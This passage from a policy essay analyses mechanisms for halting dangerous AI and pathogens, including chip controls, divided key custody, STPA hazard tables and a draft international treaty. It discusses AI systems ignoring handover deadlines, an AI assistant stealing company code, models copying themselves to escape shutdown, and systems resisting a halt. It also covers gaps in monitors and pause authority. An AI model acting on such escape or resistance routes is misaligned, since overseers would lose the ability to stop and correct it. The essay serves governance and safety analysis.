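The handover is the weak point because an AI strong enough to stop every government from building a dangerous machine is also strong enough to ignore its own deadline. Whether it hands over power depends entirely on its design. Turchin notes that a world-governing AI allows only one attempt, because a faulty one would prevent anybody from building a replacement. A world-governing AI would also have to be a military system at some stage to take control. These are reasons to take seriously Turchin's remark,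 mentioned earlier, that the best instrument of prevention is also the main risk. The remark partly applies to a world government too, but the people who run a government can refuse its orders, and an AI that did not need their cooperation would remove that check.

A more modest way to control AI is to build controls into the chips that run it. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, also wanted chips to refuse to start without a valid export licence. Supporters say smugglers take advanced chips to China and officials can't find them by checking paperwork. Some also hope such features could one day help countries enforce an agreement to limit dangerous AI.

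China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2025 to explain suspected security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden access or "kill switch". Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued the following month that such a feature would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Supporters had compared kill switches to the tool that lets people lock a stolen phone, but Reber replied that the phone's owner controls that tool. In December Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

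Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. Its technical objection to a shut-off is still sound, because someone who stole one signing key could disable chips in hospitals and power grids around the world, causing the same kind of harm as the mistaken AI halt described earlier. The objection to location checks is much weaker, because they can reveal where a chip is but can't stop it. A law could require location checks without a shut-off, although a chip that refuses to run after failing a check has both.

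### Dividing control and keeping alternatives

Divided control reduces the danger from a stolen key or a corrupt official. Suppose five bodies each hold part of a key, and any three can issue an order. If each part has a 1% chance of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is about one in 100,000. If each body is unreachable 5% of the time, also independently, the group fails to act about once in 860 attempts, compared with once in 20 for a single body. So dividing control can make the system both safer and more dependable. The benefit largely disappears if one government can put pressure on three of the five.

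The internet already divides control of the master key that protects the root of the Domain Name System. The key sits in safes at two American sites, and staff can use it only when at least three of the seven trusted people assigned to a site attend. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a signing ceremony for several days, even though the people were available. Nobody lost service, because staff had prepared the signatures then in use well in advance.

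Alternatives also need regular practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was so much better, and resumed in 2015, partly from fear of cyberattacks. Google's engineers sometimes shut down an internal service called Chubby on purpose, because other teams had begun to treat it as if it could never fail. Each planned outage exposed the programs that couldn't cope without Chubby, while engineers were ready to restore it. Operators of a pathogen network could likewise close it for a week and check whether hospitals still reported unusual illnesses. Aerosol operators could perhaps pause for a week too, since 98% of the cooling material would remain, but that would test only their ability to restart.

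Audits can reveal misuse that divided control did not prevent, provided the auditors don't depend on the operator for their information. Before 1991, international inspectors in Iraq visited the nuclear sites that the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to those they inspected. Auditors of a surveillance system would need a record of every search, and the operators would have to be unable to alter that record. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, reported 12 cases over about ten years in which employees had deliberately misused its surveillance, often to spy on partners or former partners. Several came to light only because the employees confessed.

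## Combining the safeguards: two systems worked through

A protective system needs many safeguards at once, and one can defeat another. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems in a design before they cause an accident. Analysts use it to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although, in Leveson's account, no part of it had failed. As was normal, its landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Testing the legs and the software separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

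### Unsafe commands and safety cases

An STPA analyst lists the losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. For each command, the analyst asks how it could be dangerous. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four ways: the controller may fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force too briefly or too long. The analyst then works out what could lead to each.

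In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its interceptors could launch by mistake. Leveson gives examples from a fictional system that stands in for the secret one. An operator could switch off every rule for marking old radar tracks as inactive. One mistaken entry could then enable firing with no threat in the sky. The commands to enable and cancel firing also used different channels, so an enable command could arrive after the command that cancelled it. The launcher would then treat the older command as current.

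Others have since applied STPA to AI. Mylius examined an AI research assistant that might steal its company's code, and found that even the order to shut the assistant down could be unsafe. Staff might fail to give the order, give it when nothing had happened, give it too late, or leave the assistant off long after the investigation had ended.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that runs coding agents internally. They found that an order to stop an agent could come too late even if everyone did their job, because approval took time or an alert sat in a queue. AI companies' published safety frameworks also didn't name who held several powers, including the power to pause or restrict a system. They named one authority that could expand an AI system's use,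 but none that could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these powers without publishing that they had, and the researchers couldn't check because they had no internal data.

STPA lists hazards but doesn't estimate their probabilities, so it can't supply q, the yearly chance that a system causes a catastrophe. Different analysts will also produce different lists. A safety case brings the hazards and the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, in which each large claim rests on smaller ones and each of those on evidence. Mylius argues that nobody can have high confidence in a safety case without a systematic search for hazards, because the argument doesn't address any hazard that was missed.

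### A pathogen network with power to act

Suppose today's sewage and airport sampling grew into a global network that could trigger travel limits and vaccine production. Samplers would send material to laboratories, and software would flag unfamiliar or engineered genetic sequences. A duty officer would order more samples and alert a small international panel. The panel could ask governments to apply travel limits they had agreed to in advance, and could activate contracts with vaccine manufacturers. Hospitals and samplers would then report whether the disease was still spreading, and the panel would use those reports to decide whether to continue, change or end its orders.

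| Unsafe command | Hazard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The alarm is real, but each authority waits for another | A named decision-maker and deputy, with evidence thresholds agreed in advance |
| Given wrongly | The panel limits travel because of a harmless relative of a pathogen | Independent confirmation |
| Given at the wrong time | Travel limits start after the virus is spreading in most countries | Automatic resampling and preparation while people decide |
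| Stopped too soon | The panel lifts the limits because detections have fallen, but the virus is still spreading | Hospital data that do not depend on air travel |

The last hazard can arise even when every part works. Travel limits reduce the number of flights, so airport samplers collect less material and find less virus. The panel could mistake this effect of its own order for a shrinking epidemic. Unless the limits exempt cargo, they could also ground the flights that carry vaccine ingredients, and the two orders would then work against each other.

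The two orders also need different amounts of evidence. Suppose starting vaccine production by mistake wastes $1 billion, and starting early in a real pandemic prevents $1 trillion of harm. By the earlier formula for halting an AI job, production is worth starting if the alarm has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. If mistaken travel limits cost $20 billion and justified ones prevent $200 billion of harm, the threshold for limiting travel is about 9%. In the earlier 1,000-site example, an unconfirmed alarm had a 2% chance of being real, which is enough to start production but not to limit travel. A confirmed alarm would justify both, even if shared faults cut its chance of being real to 30%.

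At the false alarm rate in that example, mistaken production would cost about $370 million a year. Such production could do more harm if factories had to stop making other vaccines, so the contracts should pay for spare capacity.

Another reason to start vaccine production first is that travel limits mostly just delay an epidemic. If they cut the number of infected arrivals by 90%, they set the local epidemic back by about 3.3 doublings, or 17 days if infections double every five days. That delay is much more useful if a vaccine is already being produced.

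Governments should keep the final decision on their own borders. A country that distrusts the alarm could then refuse to limit travel, which would shorten the delay but leave some protection. The panel could bind only manufacturers that had signed contracts.

If the network lost power or data, it should issue no new travel limits and let existing ones expire on schedule unless governments renewed them. Vaccine production already under way should continue until someone ordered it to stop. The network should announce that it was down so that hospitals and national laboratories would not mistake a lack of alerts for a sign of safety.

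### Proposals for halting AI

Most of what governments and companies have agreed on so far is voluntary. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments that the Atlantic Council assesses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Later that month six American companies signed a White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Fauchet, in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), supports limits but points out that nobody has settled how to measure them or who would enforce them.

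Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it soon, have drafted a binding alternative. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes the "Off Switch" (the equipment, laws and institutions needed to stop AI development) from the decision to use it. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the danger should want the switch. That is reasonable if the switch is safe, but people can steal or misuse it from the day it exists, and it prevents a catastrophe only if someone uses it in time.

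The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

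In the draft's control loop, inspectors, cameras and national intelligence agencies report to a technical body. The body can pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. In an emergency, its director can also tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the Council's first members. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

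Under these rules, either country's inspectors can refuse to let a run start. But a government could apparently also veto a pause of its own company's work, which may make a run hard to stop. Giving both countries a veto makes the treaty easier to accept, and it would have no effect if they refused to sign. A better voting rule would keep a pause in force until both countries agreed to lift it.

| Unsafe command | Hazard | Safeguard |
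|---|---|---|
| Not given | A government vetoes the pause of a dangerous run on its own territory | A pause that one country cannot lift alone |
| Given wrongly | A false report of forbidden training shuts down models that hospitals use | Separate controls for training and use |
| Given at the wrong time | The order arrives after a model has copied itself elsewhere | Automatic pauses for single training runs |
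| Stopped too soon | An emergency limit lapses after 30 days while the danger remains | Continuation until a compulsory review |

### A wrong, missed or partial halt

As the earlier examples showed, halting training by mistake mainly wastes money, while mistakenly halting models already in use could kill people. Stopping five million training chips for a week would waste about $2.5 billion, at $3 an hour for each chip.

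The most dangerous wrong halt under the draft would be military. If a state has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows it to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action. The attacking state must say what would make it stop, and other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. That promise might not hold if the target was in a nuclear-armed country. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

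Scher and colleagues reply that a ban without enforcement would fail against a determined violator. But Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high when rivals restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and as low under an agreed halt. An agreement that depended heavily on strikes would be more like the situation with sabotage threats.

How much of this risk is acceptable depends on how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Spread over 20 years, that is about 0.5% a year. A halt that prevented half of these extinctions would still reduce total risk if it caused an equally bad catastrophe less than once in about 400 years. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% over the same period, the limit would be once in 40,000 years.

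If the authorities miss a dangerous run, they may be unable to stop the resulting AI system later. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly simple to shut down a system confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could stop one whose copies have spread to personal computers. The options they list for further research include cutting off parts of the power grid and disabling electronics over a wide area, either of which could itself be a catastrophe.

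A partial halt may fail for the same reason. If a switch stops 99% of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 double every day, their number will be back to 10,000 within a week. A halt that covers only some countries may also let less careful developers take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

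A halt that stopped large training runs but not research would also weaken over time. At full speed, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After four such years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. A research ban might prevent this, but a vague one would restrict a great deal of harmless work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but leaves open what it should cover.

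### The default state of an AI halt

The draft requires operators to power off AI hardware whenever the technical body can't verify what the hardware is doing. Like the default in OpenAI's Control Room, this rule suits training but not models that hospitals depend on. Operators should therefore train models and run them in separate facilities. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running models did, so slow cables could make a facility nearly useless for large training runs. Training facilities would stop if they lost contact with the inspectors, while the other facilities would continue to run a fixed list of approved models.

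Using a model can be harmful, though. Companies already run AI agents on their own research, and an agent that improves AI algorithms could advance the technology without a large training run. The list of approved uses would have to exclude such work, which is harder to recognise than training. If a listed model turned out to be dangerous, operators should stop it and switch its users to the local fallback.

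*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would compute only with an approved digital signature, and estimates they could be ready in one to four years. An approved program would inspect each model's inputs and outputs before the chips received permission to run. This could enforce the list without inspectors in every building. But a faulty version of the program could stop every chip that relied on it, so updates would need to be released in stages.

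### Where the safeguards conflict

Confirming an alarm takes time, which conflicts with the need to act quickly. The pathogen network can avoid much of this conflict by starting vaccine production on weak evidence but waiting a day or two for confirmation before it limits travel. By the same reversibility rule, the AI mechanism should pause a single training run without waiting for confirmation, but a person should confirm the evidence before the mechanism halts use widely. The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. That may be fast enough for a suspicious building but not for an escaping model, so local operators need the power to stop one facility immediately, and governments need a hotline.

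Diversity makes a system's parts less likely to fail together, but it also makes the system harder to understand. Leveson recommends stripping critical systems to their basics and would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. In a pathogen network, the sensors should be allowed more complexity, because a test that works differently may catch a virus the others miss. An AI halt should have a very simple switch, preferably one that physically cuts the power and uses no AI, because it may have to stop an AI that is good at finding flaws in software. Diversity belongs in the monitoring, where the draft already has the United States and China check compliance separately.

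A pathogen network should normally publish genetic sequences within hours, because vaccine makers everywhere need them. It can delay publishing a sequence that would help someone build a weapon, while still announcing the outbreak. It should also keep the markers for its blind tests secret. The AI mechanism needs more secrecy because the training code that inspectors examine could help others build the systems the treaty forbids. The draft lets inspectors see code and data under supervision but not take them away. Carlucci and colleagues recommend giving full operating data to an auditor in confidence and publishing summaries. Countries outside the Council would have to trust that auditor, so they should help choose it.

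A system that is easy to shut down is also easier to sabotage. Anyone planning to release a pathogen would want to disable the detection network first, so no single official should be able to turn off its sensors. Travel limits, however, should be easy to cancel. For AI, an attacker might trigger a halt to cripple a rival's economy, or block one to protect a forbidden training run. One person should be able to stop a single training facility, but a worldwide halt on use should require several bodies to agree. Restarting a suspicious run should be harder than stopping it. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. The effects of any such switch should be reversible, in case someone steals the code.

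The answers differ mainly because people can correct a pathogen network's mistakes in time. Doctors can still notice sick patients if the sensors fail, and governments can limit travel without the panel. An AI halt may have no such substitute once a dangerous system has spread, and the system it is meant to stop may resist.

### Evidence before authority

An independent reviewer should start with the hazard list. Two teams should write separate lists, and at least one should work without AI. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest hazards and acknowledge that this can skew which ones analysts consider. The reviewer should also ask which office can give each order and which can end it.

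The reviewer should require a trial of the pathogen network in which the panel records the orders it would have given but can't issue them. By the rule of three, five years without a wrong order would rule out only rates above about 0.6 wrong orders a year. The trial can therefore expose common mistakes but can't justify drastic powers, so the network should gain authority in steps, beginning with the power to order extra samples and vaccine preparation. Laboratories should also pass blind tests with synthetic DNA. If they detect it in all of 60 test samples, the reviewer can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 5% of similar ones. Manufacturers should produce a trial batch on time, using only the supplies they would have under travel limits.

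For the AI mechanism, the reviewer should see operators stop and restart a real facility, with a record of the time from the first alert to the stop. A separate team should try both to trigger a halt and to prevent one. Hospitals should work for a day with only their local fallback. Governments could also hide small chip clusters for inspectors to find. If inspectors found all 30 of 30 hidden clusters, that would show they miss no more than about 10% of similar clusters, though a hostile state might hide its own much better.

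In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues judged that data-centre inspections were technically ready, while location tracking and controls built into chips did not even have working prototypes. The reviewer should not approve a remote switch until engineers have built and tested one. Until then, inspectors at each site could do some of the same work more slowly.

Approval should not be permanent, because a system can become less safe without any single failure. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff accumulate exceptions to the rules, monitors set up for one AI model may not suit its replacement, and companies remove warning rules that have never caught anything. Removing such rules is especially dangerous in a protective system, where the most important rule may be one that should trigger once in a century. Auditors should track how much activity the monitors cover, how quickly alerts lead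 to action, and how many exceptions exist and how old they are.

### Withdrawing authority

Either system should lose its power to give new orders if it fails a major test, if it gives a wrong order that nobody can explain, if its operators deny auditors access, or if someone uses it for another purpose, such as tracking dissidents or hurting a competitor. A major change in the software, or in the AI models under supervision, should suspend the affected powers until new tests are complete.

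The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years, but the Council runs it and can ignore other members' recommendations. An outside reviewer would need the right to suspend specific powers without the Council's consent. The United States and China might reject this. If they did, smaller countries would have good reason not to let the Council control their chips remotely.

Withdrawing power from the pathogen panel is fairly safe. Its travel limits could end within days unless governments chose to keep them, and its sensors could go on reporting to national health agencies. Withdrawing power from an AI halt system is riskier because the training runs it had paused could resume. A reviewer should therefore be able to block new halts at once, but existing pauses on training should stay in force for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while a substitute body examines each case.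 A mistaken halt on hospital models should end immediately.

A country leaving the treaty poses a similar problem. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would probably refuse, just as North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other members would then have to choose between sanctions that might not work and an attack that might start a war.
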